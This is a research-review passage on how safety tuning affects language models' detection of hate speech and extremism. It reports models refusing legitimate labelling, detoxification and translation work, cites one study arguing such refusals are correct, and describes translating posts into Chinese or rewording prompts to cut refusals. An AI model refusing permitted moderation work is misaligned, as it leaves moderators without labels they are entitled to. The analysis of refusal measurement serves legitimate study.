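Over-flagging persists in at least one more recent model. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025, label machine-written texts that people had already labelled. The model flagged 92% of the hateful texts and 18% of the harmless ones (748 of 4,197). It wrongly flagged almost three harmless texts for every hateful text it missed. Caution may not account for all of these false alarms. Disagreement with the human labels was highest on texts by OPT, an older model, and Becker and colleagues note that the smaller models sometimes produced nonsense.

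Larger models seem to raise fewer false alarms. Wang and colleagues compared eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and small versions of Llama, on harmless comments from news sites. The commercial models flagged fewer of these comments than the open ones, and within each group the larger models tended to flag fewer than the smaller ones. About half of the comments GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained no offensive term. Because the comparison used only harmless comments, it can't show whether the larger models were better at telling harmful comments from harmless ones or just flagged fewer comments of any kind.

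Two studies of political labelling give mixed evidence on whether models are too cautious. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a language model's labels for Reddit posts about the Israel-Gaza war agreed with those of a trained annotator 87% of the time. A strong bias towards neutral labels would have lowered that figure, unless most of the posts were neutral. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) reports that Gemini placed war coverage by the BBC and the Guardian close to the political centre, while DeepSeek consistently placed it further left. Gemini's ratings could reflect caution, or the coverage could be centrist.

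### What each account predicts for polite extremism

Caution could lead a model either to flag the moderator's post about expulsion or to let it through. Calling the post extremist accuses the writer of holding an unacceptable political view, while letting it through risks missing hostility towards everyone who isn't of European descent. A model that mainly avoids accusations would let through both the post and the harmless sentence about forty refugee families moving to a town. A model that mainly avoids missing hate would flag the post, and quite possibly the harmless sentence too.

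Caution could therefore explain flagging too little or too much, so it is a testable explanation only if a researcher says in advance which mistake the model's training discouraged more. That mistake might differ from post to post. GPT-4, for example, flagged tweets found with far-right keywords more readily than tweets found with far-left ones.

The models may simply be reacting to surface cues, such as insults, the names of groups and violent topics, much as other models rely on profanity. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't assume that the models are cautious. They may have called many pro-Russian posts on Weibo neutral because the posts lacked the insults that the prompt listed, and labelled the news item about vandals "hateful" because it mentioned black women and a crime. A model that relies on such cues might flag the polite call for expulsion because it mentions ancestry,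 but it might also flag the text about refugee families for a similar reason. It would let through a friendly post signed KLASP.

The accounts' predictions differ most on how the model will rank the posts. A cautious model can still rank the call for expulsion well above the sentence about refugee families. A model that reacts to surface cues may rank the two about equally, with or without safety tuning.

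## Refusals and how they are counted

A model can be good at telling extremist posts from harmless ones and still refuse to label them. Suppose a moderator asks whether a post that calls a group vermin is extremist, and the model replies that it can't help with content that dehumanises people. The reply suggests that the model recognised what is wrong with the post, but the moderator still has no label, and software that searches the reply for a "yes" or a "no" will find neither.

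When a model refuses a legitimate task, researchers call it over-refusal. Most measurements of over-refusal come from tasks that require the model to write something, which moderators don't usually ask it to do.

### Rewriting hate speech

Im and colleagues gave nine models about 47,000 toxic texts from three English datasets and told them to detoxify each text while preserving its meaning. Refusal rates ran from 2.7% (Qwen 3) to 16.9% (Mistral) on the Davidson dataset, and from 3.7% (Mixtral) to 20.1% (Gemma 3) on ParaDetox. HateXplain produced the most refusals, which the researchers think is because it names so many social groups. Mixtral had the highest rate on HateXplain, 32.5%, despite having the lowest on ParaDetox, so a model's refusal rate on one dataset is evidently a poor guide to its rate on another.

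These rates also include replies that did the rewriting but added moral advice. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies such replies separately, as "partial refusal". A moderator can still use a reply that gives a label followed by moral advice, so Im and colleagues' rates probably overstate how often a moderator would get nothing usable.

An automatic classifier scored the refused texts as mostly more toxic than the average for their dataset. Im and colleagues conclude that swearing mattered less than toxicity, because only about 20% of the refused HateXplain texts and 50% to 60% of those from the other two datasets contained a swear word. But these shares are weak evidence without the matching figures for the texts that the models agreed to rewrite.

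The target of a text also made a difference. For each type of target, the researchers calculated

R = share of the refused texts / share of all the texts

This ratio equals the refusal rate for that type of target divided by the overall refusal rate. Averaged over models and datasets, R was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex. At these ratios, a model that refused 10% of texts overall would refuse about 16% of those about nationality and 8% of those about gender and sex. Extremist ideology is largely about nationality, religion and politics, so a moderator looking for it could get refusals more often than the overall rate.

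Refusals also varied by language. Gemma 2 refused more than 40% of the Spanish texts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese ones. Im and colleagues used this difference to reduce refusals. They translated HateXplain into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini detoxify it, and translated the results back into English. The refusal rate fell from 11.78% to 1.09%.

Translating posts into Chinese to reduce refusals may not work well for detection. Im and colleagues suspect that models refuse so rarely in Chinese because they are less sensitive to harmful Chinese text. If so, a moderator who translated posts before asking for labels would get more answers, but some would be wrong because the model failed to detect the hostility. Translation could also lose the meaning of coded terms such as KLASP if the translator doesn't know them.

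### Refusals that keep text from a classifier

Refusal can also lower detection when a different model judges the text. Toxicity classifiers are much easier to find for English than for languages like Thai, so a platform might translate posts into English and classify the translations. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, tests this approach in 17 languages. Llama 3.1, when used as the translator, refused to translate some of the toxic texts.

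A failure like this may go unnoticed. If the software passes the model's reply to the classifier, the classifier will probably score the English apology as harmless. The post then counts as non-toxic, although the classifier never processed it.

The researchers trained the same Llama model further on ordinary translation examples, and its refusals fell in every language. The retrained version translated every text in a sample of those the original had refused. The AUC of the whole system rose in 11 of the 17 languages. The English classifier was the same as before, so the improvement had to come from the text it received.

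Some of that improvement may reflect better translations as well as fewer refusals. Refusals fell in all 17 languages, but the AUC did not improve in all of them. The gains were concentrated in languages with plenty of text on the web, and the extra training could reduce accuracy in languages with little.

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* that a model should stop when it finds harmful material in an otherwise innocent task, as a professional translator would. They gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts along with tasks such as translating, summarising and polishing. The models gave harmful responses to about half of the translation requests, and the researchers counted each one as a failure. By their standard, some of Llama 3.1's refusals to translate were correct.

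Their argument is much weaker for moderation, because labeling a text "extremist" gives nobody harmful knowledge, while translating a bomb manual produces another bomb manual. All nine of their tasks required the model to write text based on the material rather than only label it.

### Asking only for a label

If models refuse mainly because they are reluctant to produce harmful text, they should refuse less often when they only have to classify it. Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) found in *Multitask Mayhem* that three chat models answered none of the harmful writing requests they were given but 23% to 80% of the harmful classification requests.

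Refusal rates on legitimate classification tasks vary a lot. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label 800 replies to harmful requests as refusals, compliance or unclear. The model declined to label 34 of them (4.25%), and a person labelled those instead. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on finding hate speech in posts that combine text and an image. Most refused almost nothing, but GPT-5 refused often.

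GPT-4o mini, an older model, refused far more often. When Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked it whether 487 memes were hateful, in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, it refused to answer for 144. To find the cause, they sent the image from each refused meme again without the caption. The model refused 72 of these images, and the researchers attributed the other 72 refusals to the text. But those refusals could also have come from the combination of text and image, or from chance variation between the two requests.

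Models refuse some writing tasks less often than this. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had models improve or draft social media posts, some of them hateful. GPT-5.6 Luna and Llama 3.1 refused less than 1% of the time, and the highest rate was 8.89%, for gpt-oss-20b. In *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), models wrote replies to counter hate speech, and only Cohere's model refused.

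| Task | Source | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting hate speech in neutral words | Im and colleagues | 2.7% to 32.5% |
| Improving or drafting posts | *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* | under 1% to 8.89% |
| Writing replies to hate speech | *Think Like a Person Before Responding* | 0% to 0.9% |
| Labelling memes | Selvanayagam and Kurti | 29.6% |
| Labelling replies to harmful requests | *SomaliBench Eval* | 4.25% |

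The ranges of refusal rates for labeling and rewriting overlap, so asking for a label doesn't guarantee fewer refusals. GPT-4o mini refused to label 29.6% of the memes but refused to rewrite only 11.78% of the HateXplain texts. The comparison is rough because the memes included images and the prompt asked for a written analysis before the label. A moderator who needs only a label would do better not to request an analysis as well.

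None of these rates comes from extremist posts. If a moderator asks a current model to label whole extremist posts, it could refuse almost none of them or well over 10%.

### Wording and filters

The wording of a request can change how often a model refuses, even when the task is harmless. One informal experiment, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, asked four models to turn 100 harmful queries into safe paraphrases, with and without the quoted phrase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more often when the phrase was included. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave poorer or incomplete answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task.

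This test was small and used older models, but its result goes against a natural assumption. In de Kock and colleagues' study of forum vocabulary, Llama refused rarely, and mostly when the prompt gave no research purpose, which suggests that stating one reduces refusals. For some other models, it may increase them. A researcher who compares two models with a single prompt may therefore be measuring how each responds to a phrase in it. Sun and colleagues also report that reframing a hate-speech task can reduce refusals.

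With an open model, a researcher can prevent refusals by restricting the output to the permitted labels. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) did this with Mistral after the model had repeatedly refused to label hate speech. This produces a label for every post, but someone still needs to check whether the forced labels are as accurate as those the model gives without the restriction.

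Some refusals don't come from the model. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes error messages, canned messages that replace the model's answer, and refusals that the model generates itself. It assumes that errors and canned messages come from a separate filter and that generated refusals come from the model's training, so only generated refusals would count as an effect of safety tuning. Selvanayagam and Kurti attribute GPT-4o mini's refusals to separate filters, but a reply such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that" could come from either source. The moderator gets no label either way, but changing the safety tuning would help only if the model generated the refusal.

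### Three ways to score a refusal

A researcher has to decide how to treat refusals before calculating recall. Suppose a model receives 1,000 extremist posts, refuses 200 and correctly flags 720 of the other 800.

| Treatment of the 200 refusals | Calculation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 720 / 800 | 90% |
| Counted as misses | 720 / 1,000 | 72% |
| Counted as flags | 920 / 1,000 | 92% |

The model's replies are identical in all three rows, but a reader who saw 90% in one study and 72% in another could easily conclude that the second model was much worse at detection.

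How refusals are counted should depend on what the moderation system does with them. A refusal should count as a miss if the post stays online and nobody looks at it, and as a flag if the platform removes every refused post or sends it to a human reviewer. Either way, the resulting figure describes the whole moderation system.

Dropping refusals instead measures how accurate the model is when it gives a label, which is closer to what someone studying safety tuning wants to know. But it measures the model's ability on all the posts only if the refused ones resemble the rest. Without that assumption, recall could have been anywhere from 72% to 92% if the model had answered every time, because it could have flagged none, some or all of the 200 refused posts.

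Im and colleagues found that models mostly refused the more toxic texts, which is a reason to doubt the assumption. If the 200 refused posts are the most overt and the model would have flagged them all, its recall without refusals would be 92%. Dropping the refused posts from the count lowers that to 90%.

The distortion grows when the remaining posts are hard. If the model flagged only 480 of the other 800, its recall would be 68% with all the posts included and 60% with the refusals dropped. Compared with an earlier version that never refused, its recall would appear to fall by 8 points because the overt posts were missing from its test, even if both versions judged every post alike.

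Refusals could also make a model look better. Models refuse more often when a text concerns nationality or religion, and some of those texts may be polite and hard to judge. If the model would have flagged only 80 of the 200 posts it refused, its recall on the full set would be 80%, and dropping the refused posts would raise it to 90%.

Published studies handle refusals differently. Sun and colleagues dropped them. Abishethvarman and colleagues asked for an extremism rating from 0 to 4 and marked any reply without a readable digit as "Uncertain", which groups refusals with badly formatted answers. Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*, counted safety messages as "hate", reasoning that the messages indicated hateful or offensive language. This rule is easier to defend when a message does indicate such language than when it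 is only an apology, which may have been triggered by a single word.

Selvanayagam and Kurti also counted refusals as "hateful", which had a large effect on their results. They report that GPT-4o mini correctly flagged 113 of 125 hateful memes, a recall of 90%, and wrongly flagged 104 harmless ones. They present these counts as excluding refusals, but their four categories add up to 487, the number of memes with refusals included. Therefore, 144 of the 217 flags were refusals, and the model labelled only 73 memes hateful. If refusals counted as misses, recall would be at most 58%.

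### Refusals on harmless posts

By the same figures, at least 31 of GPT-4o mini's refusals were on harmless memes, because only 113 of the flagged memes were hateful. One of these harmless memes had a caption about the "evolution" of Indians after August 15, 1947, the date of India's independence. A researcher who counts refusals as flags has to count that refusal as a false alarm.

Suppose the worked example also includes 1,000 harmless posts. The model refuses 100 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900.

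| Treatment of all refusals | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 90% | 5% | 2.93 |
| Counted as not flagged | 72% | 4.5% | 2.28 |
| Counted as flagged | 92% | 14.5% | 2.46 |

Treating refusals as flags raises recall by 2 points compared with dropping them, but it almost triples the false-alarm rate. If a researcher counted refusals as flags on extremist posts and as correct passes on harmless posts, d′ would be 3.10. That is higher than under any consistent rule, because every refusal would count as a correct answer.

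Some studies can't show how often models refuse harmless posts. Im and colleagues removed neutral texts from their datasets before testing, which suited a study of detoxification but left them unable to measure this rate. Without it, nobody can tell whether a model refuses because it has detected hateful content or because a post mentions a sensitive group.

### The cost to the moderator

On a platform where 1,000 of 10,000 posts are extremist, the model in this example would refuse 200 extremist posts and, at the same 10% rate, 900 of the 9,000 harmless ones. The moderator could ask human reviewers to read all 1,100, but more than four in five would be harmless. If the refused extremist posts were the most overt, the reviewers would have to read the material that automated moderation might have spared them. Without reviewers, the platform would have to choose between leaving 200 extremist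 posts online and removing 900 harmless ones.

The moderator could instead send the refused posts to a second model. That costs more and may not solve the problem if the second model's developers trained it to avoid the same subjects. Refusals are at least easier to notice than wrong labels, if the software records them separately.

All these problems arise even if safety tuning hasn't damaged the model's ability to detect extremism. If the model could have labelled every refused post correctly, the moderator would still have 1,100 posts without a label.

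## Detection after detoxification training

Testing one model on the same posts before and after training against toxic text would avoid most of the problems of comparing different models. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) did something close to this with hate speech in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*. They trained four chat models to write less toxic text and had one of them, Llama 3.2, label tweets before and after the training. Its labels were more accurate afterwards.

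### Training a model to rewrite its own abuse

Each model first continued 8,000 prompts from ToxiGen, the set of machine-written statements about minority groups, and then picked out the expressions it labeled as toxic in its own text. The most frequent became its list of warning words. The method used no human labels and no outside model. For Llama 3.2, the top five words were "hate", "lazy", "terrible", "dumb" and "stupid". Two other models had "not" on their lists, which can come from phrases such as "are not capable of being civilized".

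The model then wrote new text. Whenever it produced a word on its list, it had to answer whether the text so far was toxic. If it answered yes, it rewrote the text in inoffensive words and carried on from there. The researchers saved each original with its rewrite, which gave them 11,770 pairs from Llama 3.2, and then trained the model on the pairs with preference optimisation. For each pair, the training raises the quantity

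m = log [P(rewrite) / P₀(rewrite)] − log [P(original) / P₀(original)]

where P is the probability that the model now gives a text and P₀ is the probability it gave the text before this training. The model therefore becomes more likely to write the clean version and less likely to write the abusive one.

| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations of ToxiGen prompts | 33.7% | 8.0% |
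| Accuracy on ImplicitHate tweets | 75.7% | 84.0% |
| AUC on ImplicitHate tweets | 0.689 | 0.709 |

The test used 10,000 tweets from ImplicitHate, also called Latent Hatred, the dataset on which Llama 2 raised so many false alarms. On this evidence, training a model to write less abuse doesn't have to make it worse at recognising abuse.

Other kinds of safety tuning may not have the same effect. In the detoxification training, the model's own judgements determined which texts became training pairs, and each pair set an abusive passage beside a clean version of it. This gave the model practice at distinguishing what makes a passage abusive, even though the training did not reward correct labels. Training that only teaches refusal pairs a harmful request with an apology, which gives much less of that practice. Llama 3.2 had also been through its developer's safety tuning before the study, so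 the comparison shows the effect of adding more. The study covers one small model and tests detection of hate speech, not extremist ideology.

### More accurate, but perhaps with more misses

Accuracy rose by 8 points and AUC by only 2, so much of the accuracy gain could come from a better-placed threshold. Zhang and colleagues don't report recall or the false-alarm rate for the tweets.

The AUC may not measure ranking either. In the same study's tests on ToxiGen, every AUC equals the average of recall and the share of harmless texts that the model correctly passed, which is what happens when AUC is calculated from yes-or-no answers instead of graded scores. If the researchers did the same with the tweets, and hateful tweets were the minority, the model's recall must have fallen. For example, if one tweet in five was hateful, the published figures would imply the following.

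| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 58% | 49% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 7% |
| d′ | 1.04 | 1.43 |

The model would then separate hateful tweets from harmless ones better than before, but miss more hateful tweets because it flags fewer tweets of both kinds. This is only one possibility, since the share of hateful tweets is unknown. If that share was between about 28% and 72%, the published accuracy and AUC couldn't both have been calculated from yes-or-no answers.

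### A base model on the same task

Zhang and colleagues also tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1. Each had to print 1 for a toxic ToxiGen text and 0 for a harmless one. Both flagged all the toxic texts, but the base model also flagged 53% of the harmless ones, compared with 1% for the tuned version.

The researchers conclude that tuned models consistently do better than their base models, although their results include only one such pair. The two models differ in instruction tuning as well as safety tuning, and a base model may do badly because it doesn't follow the instruction to print a digit. The texts were probably also easy to classify, since some examples combine several statements about one group, which gives a model more evidence than a single post would.

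The tuned Llama 3.1 still produced toxic text for 39.5% of the ToxiGen prompts when the researchers asked it to continue them. A model can therefore recognise toxic text very well on a particular test and still write a lot of it, which is a reason not to expect its detection ability and its toxic output to change together.

### Refusal as a classifier

Even training that only teaches refusal should teach some detection, because a model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones to refuse the former and still answer the latter.

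Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, used this ability to find toxic replies in conversations. They showed Llama 2's chat models a conversation and asked whether it was safe to write the next turn. If the model gave "no" a probability of at least 50%, they classed the conversation as toxic. They call this the refusal approach, although it relies on the model's answer to a question rather than actual refusals.

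The study compared Llama 2 with three families of instruction-tuned models that had less safety tuning (Vicuna, FLAN-T5 and OPT-IML) and with two moderation services. One test set contained offensive replies, and the other contained subtler harm, such as biased opinions, agreement with a toxic remark, or a failure to notice that someone might hurt themselves. Each table cell gives recall, then the false-alarm rate. For the language models, both are averages over ten wordings of the prompt.

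| Classifier | Offensive replies | Subtler harm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 82% / 2% | 83% / 3% |
| Llama 2 chat, 13B | 86% / 2% | 81% / 2% |
| Llama 2 chat, 70B | 73% / 7% | 68% / 8% |
| Vicuna, 13B | 68% / 13% | 62% / 13% |
| Vicuna, 33B | 39% / 6% | 33% / 6% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 38% / 20% | 33% / 20% |
| OPT-IML, 30B | 72% / 63% | 75% / 63% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 55% / 0.5% | 64% / 0.5% |
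| Perspective API | 52% / 0.4% | 56% / 0.1% |

The Llama 2 models did better than the other language models, and a different threshold can't explain the whole gap. On offensive replies, d′ is about 3.1 for Llama 2 13B and 1.6 for Vicuna 13B. Much of Llama 2's advantage over the moderation services comes from flagging more readily, since both services have a d′ of about 2.7.

Cheruvu and colleagues say the results confirm that the approach works best with safety-tuned models. But the families differ in their pretraining and design as well as their safety tuning, and the researchers didn't test Llama 2's base version. Llama 2's largest model, with a d′ of about 2.1, also did worse than its two smaller ones, so safety tuning can't be the only factor. The wording of the prompt had a large effect on that model, whose recall on offensive replies had a standard deviation of 19 points across the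 ten versions of the prompt.

The choice of harmless text is probably a large part of why the false-alarm rates were so low. All the harmless text came from PersonaChat, in which paid volunteers chat while playing invented characters, whereas the toxic text came from other collections, one of them drawn from Reddit. A model could separate the two fairly well by topic and style. These results show that a safety-tuned model can recognise many toxic conversations, but they give little idea of how it would handle calm political talk about immigration.

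### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked inside three chat models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2, to test whether refusing depends on recognising harm. If it does, a model might be expected to register harm when it refuses and none when it answers.

Chat software adds a few markers after the user's last word before the model replies. The researchers recorded each model's internal state at the user's last word and again at the final marker. Refusal seems to depend partly on the markers. Llama 3 refused 96% of a set of harmful requests with the markers and 59% without them.

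At both points, they calculated the average state for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then gave other requests a score:

s = similarity to the harmful, refused average − similarity to the harmless, answered average

Harm and refusal occur together in both averages, so only the model's mistakes can separate them. At the user's last word, harmless requests that the model wrongly refused mostly resembled the harmless group, and harmful requests that it wrongly answered mostly resembled the harmful group. At the final marker, the pattern reversed. The model's state therefore mainly reflects harm at the user's last word and mainly reflects the decision to refuse at the final marker.

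Zhao and colleagues then added each signal to the models' internal states. Either one could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, but their effects differed when the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Strengthening the harm signal for harmless requests began to switch the models' answers from "No" to "Certainly", while the answer generally stayed "No" with a stronger refusal signal, even though models that judged the request harmful should have answered "Certainly".

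A model can therefore refuse a request that it registers as harmless, or answer one that it registers as harmful. Training can also change how one signal affects behaviour while hardly changing the other. The researchers trained the models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests, but the harm signal for those requests hardly changed. This training is the reverse of safety tuning, but the result suggests that changing which requests a model accepts can leave its ability to recognise harm largely intact.

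However, among harmful requests that the models had answered, the harm signal correctly identified 94% in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen 2. The study also included no base models, so it can't show whether safety tuning created, strengthened or weakened the signal.

Signals of this kind can also reflect the way people phrase harmful requests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on models' internal states, then replaced the harmful part of each request while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers labelled only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless. Zhao and colleagues' signal did better on a related problem, a test made up of innocent questions containing alarming words. Of the harmless questions that the models had refused, it labelled 79% to 100% as harmless.

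### When tuning favours the innocent meaning

Safety tuning may still change how a model interprets a word that has more than one meaning. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3 on racial stereotypes. Tuning lowered the share of biased answers from 50% to 8% when they asked the model openly whether it agreed with a stereotype about black people. But it raised the share of biased pairings from 64% to 91% when they asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

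They suggest that the tuned model treated "black" and "white" as colours, so the pairing task never triggered what it had learned about avoiding racism. To test this on a smaller Llama 3, they copied its internal states for the two words into a prompt that asked whether a word referred to race or colour. The score was the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", so a positive score means that the model leaned towards colour.

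| Words in the pairing task | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| "Black" and "white", introduced as colours | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.04 | −0.35 |

Sun and colleagues also replaced the tuned model's states for "black" and "white" with those from a prompt that was clearly about race. Biased pairings fell from 97% to 71%, so how the model represented the words affected its answers.

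This is a serious concern for coded language, because many coded words also have an innocent meaning. A tuned model might take "fob" to mean the device on a key ring when its base version would have kept the insult as a possible reading. But the base model's score barely changed even when names made race obvious, while the tuned model clearly distinguished the names from the colours, so the scores don't show that the base model understood race better. The base model seems to favour neither meaning in any of these cases. Tuning may have made the model settle on whichever meaning the context favours, which would hurt detection when a post gives no context and help when the moderator supplies it. That would fit Llama 3.3's much better definitions of incel words when it had ten example posts.

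### The same stereotype in different tasks

A tuned model's answers can also change with the format of the question. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models about 45,000 prompts on stereotypes about caste, race, religion and six other subjects. They calculated the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotyped choice, such as choosing "Brahmin" (a member of the highest caste) to complete a sentence about someone considered pure. The table shows results for three of the models on five of the seven tasks.

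| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Grok 4.1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose who gets a role or resource | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Choose the more plausible sentence | 16% | 70% | 77% |
| Complete a sentence | 87% | 57% | 99% |
| Fill in a blank | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Choose how a story continues | 15% | 25% | 33% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to show almost no stereotypes on one task but a great many on another. It still had the stereotyped associations, but the task format affected whether they appeared in its answers.

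Kumar and colleagues of Enkrypt AI argue that safety tuning suppresses stereotypes where a prompt looks like a test of bias, but not elsewhere. Their figures only partly fit this account. GPT-5.4-mini made stereotyped choices more often on the openly discriminatory tasks (85% on average) than on the indirect ones (47%). Grok, which they describe as less aligned, also varied widely between tasks. In the plausibility task, the marginalised group always appeared in the first sentence, so a model that tended to choose the second sentence would have looked unprejudiced. The study didn't test base models, so it can't show how much of the variation comes from safety tuning.

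The remaining associations are useful to a moderator, because a model must have learned which castes people call pure or polluted to interpret a post that relies on the idea. The fill-in-the-blank prompt called for the most "contextually logical" choice, so a model could name a stereotype without endorsing it. Detection could suffer, however, because a question such as "Is this post extremist?" might not bring out knowledge that the same model would use if the moderator asked what the writer thinks of immigrants.

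### From an internal signal to a label

A signal inside the model doesn't help a moderator unless it affects the label. Better prompts may not be enough to fix this, since GPT-4 correctly explained the antisemitic meaning of ZOG and still mislabeled the tweet.

With an open model, a moderator can read the signal directly from the model's internal states. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that flags a request when its average harm score across the model's layers is above zero. Setting it up required only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It was more accurate than Meta's guardrail Llama Guard 3 in 11 of 15 comparisons and less accurate in three. Moderators who use a commercial model through its developer's website or programming interface usually can't access its internal states.

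It is also unclear whether this signal would respond to ideology. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the harm lay in what the user asked the model to do, but a moderator only asks for a label. If the signal tracks the purpose of the request, it should stay low for every post. If it tracks alarming content, it could rise for a news report about a terrorist attack and stay low for the polite call for expulsion. The researchers found that the harm signal differed between categories of risk, so extremist ideology might have its own. To check, a researcher would have to calculate the two averages from extremist and ordinary posts, including polite ones, with the same request for a label attached to each.

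## Experiments that would separate a real loss from an artefact

To test whether safety tuning makes language models worse at detecting extremist ideology, researchers would need to train copies of one model in different ways and have every copy label the same texts. Comparing models from different developers wouldn't isolate the effect of safety tuning, because they differ in too many other respects. Neither would comparing a model with its "uncensored" version, because Fafuła found that removing refusals also changed predictions about share prices.

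### Four versions of one model

The experiment starts from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, a saved version of a model at one point in its training. The researchers make four copies, leave one unchanged, and train the other three further.

| Version | Additional training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Gives the starting level |
| Neutral | Harmless requests with ordinary answers | Shows what any further training does |
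| Refusal | Requests for toxic text, answered with refusals | Shows what safety tuning does |
| Mixed | The same refusals, plus legitimate classification requests with correct labels | Shows whether such examples prevent damage |

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained a similar set of versions from two Llama 3 chat models. Each safety example paired a jailbreak, meaning a harmful request disguised as role play or a hypothetical question, with a safe reply that the model itself had written. For the mixed version, they added harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. The table gives their results for the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters.

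| Additional training | Harmful replies to jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless lookalikes | Refusals of plain harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Neutral | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Safety examples | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Safety examples and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

Neutral training alone raised refusals of the lookalikes by 10 points. Without the version given only neutral training, Gupta and colleagues would have attributed the whole 61-point rise to the safety examples. They measured refusals and harmful replies, so it's still unknown whether their versions would differ in recognising extremist posts.

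The mixed version also trained on twice as many examples as the version with safety examples alone, so Gupta and colleagues gave it a neutral comparison of the same total length. An experiment on detection could do this with little extra training by doubling the dose at each step. If the refusal version comes in doses of 1,200, 2,400 and 4,800 examples, a mixed version with 1,200 refusals and 1,200 classification requests has the same length as the neutral version with 2,400 examples. The smallest dose is about what Gupta and colleagues used, and it was enough to make the 8-billion-parameter model refuse most of the lookalikes. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) is a precedent for varying the dose, as it reports results for one model tuned with different numbers of safety examples.

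Adding a fourth neutral dose of 9,600, to match the longest mixed version, and training each version five times at each dose makes 50 runs per starting model. The five runs at each dose of a version should differ only in their seed, the number that sets random choices such as the order of the examples. If detection fell steadily as the refusal dose rose, but not in the neutral versions, that would be much more convincing than a gap at one dose.

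An experiment that uses only a little fine-tuning could still miss an effect. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations, about 2% of its developer's instruction-tuning data, and updated only a small set of additional weights. The model's ability to tell AI-written textbook summaries from human ones stayed at the base model's level, with a d′ of −0.12. The developer's own version, trained on all the data with all weights trainable, fell to −0.50. Even if training on 4,800 refusals leaves detection intact, a commercial developer's much longer safety tuning might still impair it.

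### Choosing the classification examples

The mixed version's classification examples must not include the task it will be tested on. Laubrock added about 2,000 news texts, correctly labelled as written by a person or an AI, to the 20,000 conversations, and d′ on unseen news texts rose from −0.30 to 4.28. It reached only 0.13 with random labels, and 0.04 when the added examples involved sorting texts by topic instead. If the mixed version were trained on labelled extremist posts, it would probably classify them well regardless of how the refusals had affected it.

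Its examples should therefore come from other kinds of moderation, such as spotting scam emails or medical misinformation, with about as many "no" answers as "yes" answers. They would teach the model that it may label unpleasant material without teaching it what extremism looks like. Narrow examples can also make a model worse on other material. In Laubrock's results, the training that worked well on news made answers worse than chance on short chat messages (d′ = −0.58), because the features that identified AI-written news didn't identify AI-written chat.

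Practice at judging safety may also change a model's threshold for flagging text more than its ability to tell safe text from unsafe. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares a model that learned to judge safety only after pretraining with one that also practised during pretraining. The extra practice raised recall of unsafe responses from 80% to 91% but lowered precision from 98% to 95%. If the test contained equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% to 4.9%, while d′, a measure of the ability to discriminate, rose only from 2.9 to 3.0. A mixed version with higher recall than the refusal version could likewise have a lower threshold without discriminating any better.

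### Finding a suitable starting model

Most released chat models have already had some safety tuning, so an experiment that starts from one of them measures the effect of adding more. When a developer publishes the training data, researchers can instead take the base model and repeat the instruction tuning without the safety examples. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open collection of training data and models, reports one such test. It calls the safety data "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that the safety data had little effect on other abilities, but its tests didn't cover detecting extremism.

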